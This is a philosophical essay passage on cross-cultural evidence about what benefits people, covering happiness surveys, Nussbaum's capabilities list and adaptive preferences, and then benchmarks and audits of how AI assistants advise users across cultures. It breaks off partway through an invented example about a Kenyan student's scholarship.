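In most of the surveys described so far, researchers decided what to count as doing well and asked people how well they were doing. Other researchers have asked people what happiness is, how happy an ideal person would be, or which of several lives they would choose. A few have asked people to comment on a list of goods or suggest their own. The answers are mainly evidence of universal recognition, but because they are reflective judgments, they are also some evidence about what really benefits people.

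### Definitions of happiness

In *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016) asked 2,799 adults in 12 countries to answer the question "What is happiness for you?" in their own words. The researchers divided each answer into as many as six parts, and two trained people in each country sorted the parts into categories. This produced 7,551 definitions. Another 48 participants answered that happiness doesn't exist.

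The researchers worked in countries where they had interested colleagues. India was the only Asian country in the study and South Africa the only African one. The researchers found participants in public places and by word of mouth. All the participants were between 30 and 60 and lived in cities, and most had full-time jobs, so we can't assume that the percentages hold for whole countries.

A little over two-fifths of the definitions described a state of mind. The most common state was what Delle Fave and colleagues call inner harmony, which covers inner peace, balance, contentment, and a general well-being of mind and body. It ranked first in every country except Croatia, where people mentioned satisfaction more often. Psychologists usually associate harmony with East Asia, but no East Asian country took part.

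None of our three lists includes inner harmony, though it resembles the equanimity that Buddhists recommend. Before adding it, we should look at what people wrote. Among those who mentioned harmony, 70 per cent of the Norwegians mentioned balance and fewer than 8 per cent contentment, while 8 per cent of the South Indians mentioned balance and 59 per cent contentment. The two groups agree about harmony partly because the researchers put both answers under one heading. *Psychometric properties of the Harmony in Life Scale*, which tests a questionnaire in South Africa and Ghana, also warns that harmony may have different nuances in different cultures.

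Most of the other definitions concerned people's circumstances, above all family and other relationships. The coders distinguished several reasons for valuing relationships outside the family. About 27 per cent of the answers about these relationships referred simply to having friends and other important people in one's life, which the coders called "intrinsic value". Another 26 per cent were about sharing experiences, and only 18 per cent were about getting support, respect or recognition. These answers suggest that people value friends for more than their usefulness, and they are better evidence of this than praise for helpful neighbours, although "intrinsic value" is the coders' phrase and not the participants'.

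Delle Fave and colleagues had expected people in more traditional countries to mention family most, but 61 per cent of Norwegians mentioned it, compared with 18 per cent of Mexicans and 10 per cent of Argentinians. This doesn't mean that Argentinians care little about their families. The researchers suggest that people in traditional societies take family for granted, as an "almost invisible" part of life. They may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they needed separate ones for Norway, Hungary and Italy.

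Language may be another reason. The Spanish word for happiness comes from the Latin *felicitas*, which the researchers say people understood mainly as an inner state, while the English word shares a root with "happen". An Argentinian might therefore describe a feeling where a Norwegian describes her circumstances, even if both would say their families matter most. We can learn very little from what people leave out when they answer an open question.

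Autonomy made up less than 4 per cent of the definitions about states of mind. Among people who gave at least one such definition, 13 per cent of Norwegians and 13 per cent of South Africans mentioned autonomy, but fewer than 3 per cent of Americans and fewer than 2 per cent of South Indians did. We might have expected more Americans to mention it if directing one's own life were a peculiarly American ideal, but they may take it for granted, as Argentinians may take family for granted. Or they may think autonomy makes life better without being part of happiness, which would be consistent with Hooker's view, since he lists autonomy as a separate good.

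The study also gives some support to the suspicion that class affects people's ideas of a good life. The odds of describing happiness as a state of mind were more than twice as high for participants who had been to college as for those who had only finished secondary school. The college-educated were less likely to mention family, health or their standard of living. By contrast, standard measures of a country's culture, such as individualism, accounted for less than 6 per cent of the variation in whether people mentioned any given subject.

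Nationality can also be a misleading guide to people's answers. In India, the researchers sampled people around Delhi and in Tamil Nadu, in the south. Religion or spirituality was mentioned by 16 per cent of people in Tamil Nadu and 1 per cent around Delhi, a larger difference than between any two of the other countries in the study.

### How happy an ideal person would be

People who agree about what happiness is might still disagree about how much of it is best. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* uses two surveys with almost 20,000 participants in 66 countries. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about satisfaction with life, then did so again as they thought "the ideal or perfect person" would.

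In the larger survey, which covered 49 countries, 97 per cent thought the ideal person would be at least a little happy, but only about 15 per cent chose the highest possible score. In Germany 86 per cent put the ideal at "very happy" or higher. In Bhutan more than 80 per cent put it below "very happy", as did at least 70 per cent in Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan. The average ideal was 7.45 out of 9 in north-western European countries and 6.51 elsewhere.

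The researchers scored each country on how WEIRD it was, based on individualism, schooling, technology, income and democracy. Countries with higher scores tended to have higher ideal levels of happiness. The correlation was 0.56, and it was still 0.51 after the researchers allowed for how satisfied people actually were. They also considered whether a habit of picking extreme numbers could explain the differences. That habit is more common in less developed countries, so it should have raised the ideals reported there rather than lowered them.

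The paper suggests that people in north-western Europe may have been able to think about maximizing happiness because they had less trouble surviving. Warm water from the Gulf Stream gives the region mild winters, and it has had relatively few natural disasters and deadly diseases. The correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it, and even if it is true, it wouldn't show whether Germans or Ghanaians have the better ideal.

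These results are consistent with Fletcher's view, since he includes happiness on his list but doesn't say how much weight it should have. Almost everyone seems to regard happiness as good, but people disagree about how much is enough. A hedonist who thinks more pleasure is always better for a person has more to explain, though she can point out that the questionnaire was about satisfaction, which is not the same as pleasure.

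A more serious difficulty is that people asked about a "perfect person" may describe what they admire rather than what they think is good for someone. One statement in the questionnaire is that if you could live your life over, you would change almost nothing. A woman in Osaka may not agree, because she thinks a perfect person would always be trying to improve. But she may still think that a woman who was fully satisfied would be better off. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether participants described the person they would like to be or the person they thought they ought to be. Only the first of these is clearly about what benefits someone.

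### Choosing between three lives

Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, avoided this problem by asking 3,728 people in nine countries to choose whether they wanted a happy life, a meaningful life or a *psychologically rich* life. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* describes a happy life as having comfort, joy and security, and a meaningful life as having purpose, significance and coherence. It describes a rich life as interesting and varied, with new experiences that change how a person sees things.

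According to Scientific American, between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent of respondents in each country chose the happy life, and between 14.2 and 38.5 per cent chose the meaningful life. The rest chose the rich life. Quartz reports that 17 per cent chose it in Germany, 16 per cent in Japan, Korea and India, and 7 per cent in Singapore, and that it was no more popular in Western or wealthy countries than in others.

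A happy life was the top choice everywhere, which is compatible with the finding that maximizing happiness is a Western ideal. One survey measured which kind of life people put first, and the other measured how much happiness they consider ideal. A man in Tokyo can prefer a happy life to a meaningful one and still think that being fairly happy is enough.

The choice of a rich life by a minority may be evidence that some people value knowledge or beauty, about which the ethnographies and satisfaction surveys offered little evidence. Rich experiences are sometimes neither pleasant nor meaningful, so someone who wants a life full of them seems to want something besides pleasure. She may want to understand the world, or to see and hear remarkable things, but we don't know which, and she may only want to avoid being bored.

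Oishi and colleagues also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been richer. This question is harder to answer with a slogan because it is about something that happened to the person, but people can be wrong about how their lives would otherwise have gone.

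We can't use these choices to test a list item by item. Someone who chooses the happy life probably imagines it with friends, and we can't tell whether that person would still want it without them. Nussbaum's list is especially hard to test this way because it covers only what a just society owes people and, as she told Ethos, leaves the rest to their own religious or secular views. If most people in Ghana put meaning before happiness, or most people in Germany do the reverse, she has no reason to change any of her ten items.

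### Consultations with poor people

Lists like Nussbaum's are partly for the benefit of people who have little money or power, so it makes sense to ask those people what they would include. The largest attempt was *Voices of the Poor*, for which the World Bank collected the views of more than 60,000 poor people in the 1990s. Some came from earlier studies of poverty. For the rest, researchers in 23 countries held discussions in villages and slums about what makes a life good or bad.

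People talked about having enough to live on, being healthy, getting on well with their families and neighbours, feeling safe, having peace of mind, and being free to choose and act. Most of this is on Nussbaum's list in some form. Gasper (2014), in *Logos, Pathos and Ethos in Martha C. Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach*, says her priorities seem compatible with the study. He also points out that the study contains no complete life stories, because the researchers "processed and pigeonholed" what people said. They had to decide, for example, whether a remark about a leaking roof was about housing, health or shame.

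Another problem is that, at least in many cases, people knew the discussion was about poverty. A farmer with an hour to tell an important visitor what is wrong with his life will probably mention the road and the well, even if he also loves music. He may leave out music only because he doesn't expect a development bank to do anything about it.

In *Visions of Development* (2002), the development economist David Clark compared philosophers' lists with what people said in two poor communities in South Africa, a small rural town and a settlement near Cape Town. People there especially valued jobs, housing and education. Clark found that their ideas were broadly consistent with Sen's and Nussbaum's, but he thought the two philosophers had said too little about the practicalities of survival, people's states of mind, and recreation.

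The mention of recreation gives some support to Finnis and Nussbaum, who both list play, because it suggests that play isn't only a concern of well-off people. The emphasis on jobs is harder to interpret. If people want a job for the wages, it is a means to other things and wouldn't belong on Finnis's or Fletcher's list. It could still belong on Nussbaum's, because she is listing what governments must secure, and she already includes the right to seek employment.

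For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit started from Nussbaum's list and interviewed people in Israel and England, many of whom were disadvantaged or worked with people who were. They asked about the ten items on the list, whether anything was missing, and which items mattered most. Berges, in *Interview with Jonathan Wolff*, says they wanted an account of disadvantage rich enough to connect with what people really suffer from, and that they concluded money can't always make up for disadvantage.

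They kept all ten and added several. They added being able to do good to others, including by showing gratitude, and being able to live within the law without having to cheat to get by. They also added understanding the law and being able to speak the local language. An immigrant who can't read a letter from the housing office is probably more likely to think of these goods than a professor with a secure job and a passport.

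Doing good to others is the most important addition here. A poor person may feel worse about never being able to give anything than about receiving too little. Fletcher's list includes virtue, which covers part of this, but a generous person may have nothing to give. The other additions look more like means. Speaking Hebrew is a great advantage in Haifa, but it would be strange to say that it benefits everyone in itself.

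The interviewees gave less importance to play and contact with other species than to the items they valued most, which were life, health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and the use of one's senses and mind. This fits the idea that people in different places can recognize the same goods while caring much more about some than others, but the interviewers talked to people in only two fairly rich countries.

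Wolff and de-Shalit also argue that it matters to people to be able to stay at a certain level as well as reach it. A cleaner who has enough to eat this week but may lose her job next week is worse off than one with the same food and a permanent contract. Nussbaum accepted the point in *Creating Capabilities*, and calls it "capability security". The people in *Voices of the Poor* had also worried about security. It concerns how firmly someone has the other goods, so it isn't exactly an eleventh good, but it is a real change that came from outside Nussbaum's own work.

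People may forget something obvious when asked an open question, but if they are shown a list, they may agree to everything on it out of politeness. Nussbaum defends having a list by citing Plato's *Meno*, where a speaker worries that you can't find something if you have no idea what you are looking for. The economic anthropologist Polly Hill thought instead that the things that really matter in fieldwork are the ones you had no inkling of before you went. Both are partly right, so researchers could ask the open question first, show the list afterwards, and give more weight to what people add or reject than to what they accept. They should also ask what people would give up, because it is easy to say that all fourteen things are important.

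### What Nussbaum learned in India

In a note in *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum says that discussions with people in India led her to change her list, giving more emphasis to bodily integrity, control over one's environment (including property rights and employment), and dignity and not being humiliated. She finds this odd, because Western feminists had criticised these same ideas as male and Western, which was partly why she had said less about them in earlier versions.

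If this is what happened, it is a striking reply to the charge of parochialism, because the Indian women wanted the Western ideal that Western critics thought they were protecting them from. A woman whose husband beats her, or whose brothers-in-law can take her land when he dies, can see the value of owning property and being safe at home without learning it from Western philosophy.

It is less clear how much the conversations contributed. Gasper notes that Nussbaum's book relied on two visits to India, in March 1997 and December 1998, each a few weeks long. Her programme was busy, and she finished the preface shortly after the second visit. He gives her credit for going, as most philosophers who write about global justice have not. But she tells the stories of only two women at any length, Vasanti in Ahmedabad and Jayamma in Trivandrum, and he suspects she may have met each of them just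 once and talked through an interpreter.

She also doesn't say who suggested which change, or what she decided not to change. Some of her other notes credit documents rather than conversations. She mentions a 1994 United Nations conference on population in connection with reproductive health, and the Indian constitution in connection with discrimination. Her 2000 and 2011 versions of the list differ only in small details, although she spent much more time on India in the years between. Perhaps the people she met had no further objections, but we can't tell without a record of what they said.

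How she met them also matters. Vasanti had received help from the Self Employed Women's Association, which lends money to poor women and teaches them to stand up for themselves. Women who have joined such an organisation know a great deal about dependence and independence, but a visitor who meets people through it will hear less from women who knew about it and decided not to join.

An objection might also have made little difference, since Nussbaum gives weight only to informed desires and, as Gasper points out, expects these to converge on her list. In *Creating Capabilities* she says her abstract arguments can defend capabilities that Vasanti might not have defended. That is reasonable for a philosopher to say, but it means Vasanti could do little to remove an item from the list, though she could help add one.

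### Why some answers count for less

Nussbaum uses the lives of two Indian women to explain why she doesn't simply accept what people tell her. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for many years, while only men got the better-paid work. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma didn't protest or even get upset, because that was how things were. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She hated the violence but seems to have regarded it as part of a woman's lot. If an interviewer had asked either woman at the time whether equal pay or bodily integrity belonged on a list of entitlements, she might have shown little interest.

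Answers like these would reflect adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster, who made the idea well known in the 1980s, compared it to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's opinion is poor evidence about the grapes because he would have held it whatever they tasted like. Similarly, if Jayamma would have accepted her wages whether or not they were fair, her acceptance doesn't show that they were.

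Sen cites a 1944 survey of the health of widows and widowers near Calcutta, taken the year after a famine in Bengal. Almost half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so it is very unlikely that they were so much healthier than the men. The widows had probably learned not to expect much, or not to complain.

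These examples show that discounting an answer can be justified, but not all adaptation is a mistake. Nussbaum herself mentions children who wish they could fly like birds, and who are probably better off when they stop. Most of us adjust our hopes to our abilities as we grow up, and we call it good sense. So to justify discounting someone's answer, we have to show both that she has adapted and that what she has adapted to is bad.

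The risk of arguing in a circle is greatest here. If we say that giving up on school differs from giving up on flying because school is on the list, we are using the list to discount the people who disagree with it. A better answer, which doesn't rely on the list, is that a government can build a school but nobody can make a child fly. That isn't enough, because a government could also give every child a trumpet, and a girl who has never wanted one doesn't have an adaptive preference. We still need reason to think that a girl who has given up on school would want to go, and would be glad of it, if she had the chance.

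Nussbaum faces another difficulty over how much oppression affects what people want. Gasper finds her surprisingly optimistic that it has little effect. For example, she says regimes are unstable when they fail to provide health, security or liberty, which suggests that people keep wanting these things even when they can't have them. If that is true, most people's answers should be fairly reliable, and she has less reason to discount the answers of those who reject an item on her list. If oppression affects people's desires more than she thinks, she can discount more answers, but she can't be so confident that people's desires will converge on her list.

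### When discounting is fair

Jaggar asked who has the authority to decide whose judgments count. Part of the answer is to adopt rules that don't depend on who applies them, and the cases above suggest four such rules.

1. We should have evidence that something restricted the person's options or her freedom to speak, apart from the fact that she gave an answer we don't like.
2. The restriction should be of a kind that would lead people to give that answer.
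3. We should treat approval in the same way as rejection when people give it under similar pressure.
4. We should say in advance what would make us stop discounting.

The Bengali widows satisfy the first rule. We know about their deprivation from other sources, rather than inferring it from their saying that they were well. Jayamma satisfies it too, because we know the kiln never gave women the better-paid work.

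Gasper's discussion of religious celibates and hermits shows why we need the second rule. Nussbaum argues that even people who have given up sex have reason to want the opportunity for it, because otherwise giving it up would mean nothing. She also says that hermits seek affiliation, for example by praying for others. Gasper replies that many hermits may disagree, and that some want no connection with anyone except the divine. Some hermits are poor, but we can't dismiss their view of friendship for that reason alone, because poverty doesn't usually lead people to want to be alone, and many poor people depend heavily on their families.

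Defenders of lists most often forget the third rule. People with many choices learn to value them, just as people with few learn to do without. A law student in Chicago who says that autonomy is essential has heard the same from her teachers, parents and friends. If we discount Jayamma's silence because of her circumstances, we should at least ask whether the student's circumstances explain some of her enthusiasm.

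An example from Nussbaum, which Gasper repeats, illustrates the fourth rule. Some well-educated women who choose to wear a burka have lived without one for a time. This is evidence against the explanation that they wear it only because they know nothing else, so we should accept that they prefer it. They don't think other women should be without the choice, so Nussbaum can accept their testimony and keep her list. Someone who believed that uncovered dress was itself good for every woman would find their testimony harder to reconcile with that belief.

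Hardship doesn't explain the answers to the survey about ideal happiness well, so by the same rules, someone who thinks that more happiness is always better has no right to discount them on that ground. People in poorer countries did have lower ideals on average, and some Ghanaians and Pakistanis may have lowered their hopes. But Japan is rich, safe and well educated, and at least 70 per cent of the Japanese participants also put the ideal below "very happy". *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that Latin Americans were about as satisfied with their lives as north-western Europeans but had lower ideals.

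Suppose a hermit grew up in a happy family, had close friends at university, and left a good job to live alone. He has enough money to go back, and his old friends would be pleased to see him. After twenty years he says that friendship was pleasant but his life is no worse without it. We have no reason under any of the four rules to discount his answer. An objective list theorist may still believe he is missing something, but she will have to argue with him about friendship, because she can't explain his answer by anything that happened to him.

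## What happens when one AI assistant serves users everywhere

A philosopher who thinks the hermit is missing something can write an article about friendship, and the hermit can ignore it. A company that builds an AI assistant has more influence. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing vast amounts of text. People ask them whether to leave a husband, change jobs or move home to look after a parent. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than a billion people use such AI systems every month.

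If an assistant should do its users good, and not just answer their questions correctly, its developer needs some idea of what is good for them. Even without a written list, the assistant's advice will favor some goods over others. Suppose that whenever a user asks about a job offer, the assistant mentions the salary and the chance to learn but never the friends the user would leave behind. Its developer has in effect given friendship a low weight, whether or not anyone at the company meant to. A popular assistant with this habit gives the same poor advice in many countries at once, whereas a village counsellor who undervalues friendship affects only one village, and the villagers can ask someone else.

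### Marking answers against a list

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models, was designed to test assistants against a list of goods. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) started from the six subjects in VanderWeele's index, which run from happiness to financial security. VanderWeele had chosen the first five because almost everyone wants them for their own sake, and added financial security only as a means of keeping them. His criteria are close to asking whether people everywhere recognize something as good, rather than whether it benefits them.

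Hilliard and colleagues added a seventh subject, faith and spirituality, whereas VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not one of its main components. One reason Hilliard and colleagues give is research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, suggesting that people active in a church tend to do better in other parts of life. That would make religion useful, but not a basic good. They also say that many religious people regard communion with God as central to flourishing. This is a better reason for putting faith on a list, though an atheist could reply that it applies only to believers.

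The benchmark has 1,229 questions. About 69 per cent have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and world religions. The rest ask for advice, such as how to tell whether one is becoming too isolated. Another language model, acting as an expert, marks the advice using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user could act on it. "Experts" on the other subjects also mark the advice if they rate it as relevant to their subjects. A reply about retirement savings can therefore earn marks for relationships if it tells the user to talk to her family.

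Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. If a model scored 90 on one subject and 40 on another, its ordinary average would be 65, but its geometric mean would be √(90 × 40) = 60. They chose this method so that a model couldn't make up for a serious weakness by doing very well elsewhere.

The method also gives every subject the same weight for every user, so faith counts as much as health for both a nun in Manila and an atheist in Prague. None of our three philosophers thinks the basic goods have equal weight in everyone's life. And because the overall score is a geometric mean, a developer can raise it most by improving the lowest scores. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models, scored 43 for faith and 83 for health. Ten more points for faith would have raised its overall score by about 2.2 points, while ten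 more for health would have raised it by about 1.2.

o3 scored 72 out of 100 overall. No model reached 90, the standard that Hilliard and colleagues set, though they admit it is somewhat arbitrary. On average the models did best on finances (81) and worst on faith (35). Developers have since released many newer models, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest, but they are still hard to interpret. The low faith score could mean that the models neglected religion, or that the judging model penalized answers for lacking religious advice that many users wouldn't have wanted. Hilliard and colleagues had not yet compared the judging model's marks with those of human experts.

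Some of the questions are also plainly American. More than a fifth of the benchmark consists of questions about character with a correct answer. The printed example describes two actions and asks which are clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". In one, someone talks to their mother on the phone for a whole shift at work, and in the other, someone helps a friend escape from prison. Confucius, who didn't admire the man who reported his own father for theft, might have answered questions like these incorrectly. But he would only have been wrong about American opinion, which means the questions test whether a model knows what Americans think, not whether it can help anyone become a better person.

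Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that relying on models trained mainly on English text may tilt the benchmark towards Western psychological frameworks, and that they haven't examined how models might affect people in other countries. They also didn't follow users to find out whether the advice improved their lives.

### Guessing how satisfied people are

An assistant could have the right list and still give bad advice because it is wrong about people's lives. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately language models predict life satisfaction in different countries. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and gave four models a description of each person, including age, education, income, health, country and how free the person felt. The models then predicted how satisfied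 each person was with life, on a scale from 0 to 10.

The guesses were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, depending on the model. An ordinary statistical formula was off by 1.37, but the comparison favours the formula because the researchers fitted it to four-fifths of the survey answers before testing it on the rest. The models had no such preparation.

The models underestimated how much satisfaction differs between countries. After the researchers adjusted for people's individual circumstances, satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above, but the models predicted differences of only about half a point in either direction. Their predictions were too low for Mexicans and Peruvians and too high for Ethiopians and Zimbabweans. Errors also tended to be larger in poorer countries where fewer people use the internet, probably because the models were trained on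 less text from those countries.

The models also misjudged which things go with a satisfying life. Three of the four overrated education, and all four underrated how much it matters whether people feel free. Feeling free is closer to acting willingly than to making decisions alone, so a model can underrate it and still overvalue autonomy by being too quick to recommend that people decide alone.

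Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that models rely too much on similarities between words. To test this, they wrote fake research papers about absurd habits. In one set, people who used origami birds as messengers were more satisfied with life, and people who spoke with household objects were less satisfied. They then asked the models to guess how satisfied people were who had unmentioned habits whose descriptions fell between these two, such as speaking to house plants. For three of the models, the guesses shifted gradually as the wording moved from one fake finding towards the other. A model that works like this might judge an unfamiliar local form of friendship by whichever familiar custom sounds most like it.

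When the researchers told Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa are less satisfied on average than people in most other regions, its guesses for that region improved. Its guesses for Latin America also changed, although the researchers had told it nothing specific about Latin America.

All four were older models, and newer ones may do better. Predicting satisfaction also differs from knowing what benefits people, as the example of the detective who wrongly believed she had solved her case shows. But some of the errors would matter on any theory. Income made more difference to satisfaction in poorer countries than in richer ones, and the models' predictions failed to reflect this. An assistant that made the same error might tell a man in Ethiopia that a small raise isn't worth a longer commute, when for his family it is.

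### Growth, family and stereotypes

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined the advice that three AI models give. It used 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on the discussion site Reddit, in forums about careers, friendships, and men's and women's lives. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town, and the models had to choose one. The researchers used a language model to name the main value behind each option, then sorted the values into four groups. All three models tended to choose exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. One comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the tendency isn't limited to models from American companies.

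We can't yet conclude that the models undervalue friendship. People rarely ask strangers for advice about a friendship that is going well. If the option labelled "connection" often meant staying close to someone unkind, a wise adviser would often have rejected it too. It would help to know what thoughtful people from several countries would have chosen in the same cases, but Chen, Choi and colleagues didn't compare countries.

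*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) is an audit that put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one dilemma, an eldest child has the chance of a career abroad, but their parents are ageing and their younger siblings can't manage alone. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). According to the audit, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria.

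These gaps are not very reliable. Jeripity Venkata estimated local values from World Values Survey answers that match the dilemmas only loosely. Attitudes to divorce, for example, stand in for attitudes to arranged marriage. The estimates are also inconsistent, since India's figure for women's careers is 2.08 in the main text and 1.00 in the appendix.

The scores for the advice itself are easier to interpret. The average was 4.23 for questions in English that mentioned no country, 3.05 for questions in English from a user who said she was from India, and 4.40 for users who said they were from Germany. The Indian average is almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so the models didn't simply give everyone American advice. However, the judging models had each user's country as input, and their own biases about Indians and Germans may have affected the scores.

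Adapting advice to a user's country can also be a mistake. A woman in Chennai may ask for career advice because she disagrees with her family, and an assistant that assumes she shares their values would be taking their side. Japan was the only country where the models' advice seemed less individualist than local opinion, and Jeripity Venkata thinks this is because the models applied an outdated stereotype to Japanese users. The finding depends on the same doubtful comparison, but the worry about stereotyping is reasonable. People around Delhi and people in Tamil Nadu gave very different answers about happiness, so even an accurate picture of "Indian values" would mislead an assistant about many Indians.

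A better audit would change a user's country and her priorities separately. In one set of questions, the user would always say that her parents matter more to her than her career, and only her country would change. In another, only her priorities would change. If the advice depended more on her country than on her priorities, the model would probably be relying on a stereotype. The auditors would have to allow for practical differences between countries, such as the cost of a nurse or the chance of getting a visa.

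Advice can also be slanted by what it leaves out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) argues that models are likely to leave religion out of everyday ethical advice because they tend towards a Western, secular outlook. It also cites Buyl and colleagues, who compared 19 models, found that ideology varied with the region each model came from, and doubted that complete neutrality is possible. If a Muslim asks whether to take out a loan with interest, an assistant that discusses only the monthly payments has missed an important religious question. But a user who has never mentioned religion may not want to hear about it, and the assistant can't always know which goods are relevant unless it asks.

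### A shared core that users complete

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, want developers to do more than prevent harm. *Alignment* means making AI systems act in line with human goals or values. In *positive alignment*, as Laukkonen and colleagues define it, a system also actively supports human and ecological flourishing.

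They warn against choosing one account of flourishing for everybody. Aristotle, the Confucians and the Buddhists disagreed about what flourishing is, and people's needs change with age and circumstances. They say a system that served the whole world and assumed a single doctrine would reproduce "cultural hegemony at scale". They prefer systems that can represent several ideas of a good life and help users think about the conflicts between them.

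They suggest, however, that developers anchor their systems to values that recur in many cultures and let users and communities decide the rest. Their examples are bodily and psychological safety, and the ability to form relationships, exercise agency, make sense of one's life and take part in a moral community. These values are more like Nussbaum's capabilities than Fletcher's goods, since most are things people should be able to do. They don't include beauty or play, for which the evidence from other cultures is thin. Like Nussbaum's items, they may lose support once they are specific enough to guide an assistant.

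Users and their communities can also disagree. Suppose the elders of a village adapt an assistant to encourage girls to marry young, and a girl there asks it how to stay at school. It can't do what both want. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from guidance that someone imposes on her, which suggests that the assistant should put the girl first. But that gives individual choice considerable weight, which the elders may not accept.

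Developers already publish accounts of how they want their models to behave, and Laukkonen and colleagues describe two of them. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how a model should deal with conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, other developers who use its models, and users. A December 2025 update added directives to love humanity, be curious and be warm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is about eighty pages long and relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. It describes a curious, honest, caring and open-minded character.

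These qualities are virtues in an assistant, not goods for its user. A kind and honest person can still give bad advice about marriage. Laukkonen and colleagues would like future versions to specify which dimensions of well-being a model should support, which traditions shape its ideas of virtue and meaning, and how it should balance conflicting conceptions of a good life.

Both companies have also consulted the public. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited a thousand people to write principles for an AI system, and worked with Anthropic to train a model on those principles. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec that they disagreed with, but rejected some of their proposals as too risky. Consultation can reveal goods that a company's staff have overlooked, just as Wolff and de-Shalit found goods missing from Nussbaum's list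 by asking people about it. But the company still decides which suggestions to accept, and a survey of a thousand people spread evenly across a hundred countries would include only ten from each.

### Adding up flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, offer something closer to a formula. They propose measuring what AI systems do to six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They multiply each by a weight and add the results:

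F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

F stands for flourishing, and the other capital letters stand for the six kinds of well-being in the order just given. The weights (ω₁ to ω₆) add up to 1. They represent a society's preferences, and Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set them. Supporters of *buen vivir* might welcome the inclusion of planetary well-being, which none of our three philosophers lists in this form.

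The framework builds on VanderWeele's six subjects. Ruan and colleagues say research has shown that nearly every person and culture studied values them, and they cite the Global Flourishing Study. But participants in that study mainly reported how well they were doing in these respects, and someone who reports having good relationships hasn't said how much she values them.

In a simple weighted sum, a large gain in one kind of well-being can outweigh a serious loss in another. Ruan and colleagues try to prevent this by adding conditions that should be met before an organisation expands its use of an AI system. Total flourishing should be higher than it would have been without the system, no kind of well-being should fall below an agreed minimum, and no group should suffer an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under other weights and measures, and no feasible alternative should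 do better. They imagine a company whose output rises by 15 per cent while its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it.

The condition about other weights is especially sensible, since it would show when a favourable result depends on a choice of weights that nobody has justified. But the framework is better suited to judging a system's effects on thousands of people than to advising one of them. If most people in a country care more about money than about religion, that doesn't mean a nun there should. Ruan and colleagues say they are not offering a "ready-made universal reward function", meaning a score that developers everywhere could train their systems to maximise.

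### Whether pluralism takes a side

Laukkonen and colleagues concede that not everyone accepts even the recurring values they identify, and that some political and cultural traditions put collective stability or the authority of institutions first. They therefore also want developers to choose values that support, or at least allow, liberty and pluralism, so that communities can keep discussing how to live.

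One objection is that this is itself a substantive view about how people should live. A father who believes that false religious teaching endangers his children's souls won't regard an assistant as neutral just because it explains five religions fairly. Some governments also reject the idea. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Chinese law requires generative AI systems to align with core socialist values.

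They accept the objection. They say there is no "view from nowhere", and that any attempt at alignment reflects a cultural vantage point that many people will find unsatisfactory or even harmful. When values are fundamentally opposed, anyone designing an AI system has to choose between them.

There is a case for choosing to make an assistant pluralist, though admitting to the choice doesn't justify it. Developers might be wrong about what is good for people, and users are more likely to discover a mistake if they can ask for other points of view. A devout woman can ask a pluralist assistant for advice that follows her religion, but a woman with doubts can't get much help from an assistant that will discuss only one religion. This argument doesn't assume that autonomy is good in itself, so some people who deny this could still accept it. It won't convince anyone who is sure that hearing about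 other ways of life does harm. The *Daodejing* seems to take that view when it praises villagers who never visit the next state.

### An illustration: Grace's scholarship

The following case is invented. Grace is 23 and lives in western Kenya. She has won a scholarship for a two-year degree in Canada, but her father has had a stroke, her mother can't lift him, and her brothers are still at school. She asks an AI assistant whether she should decline the scholarship and stay to care for her parents.

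Suppose the assistant uses a list with fixed weights. It scores each option from 0 to 10 for three goods.

| Option | Knowledge | Achievement | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Decline | 4 | 4 | 9 |

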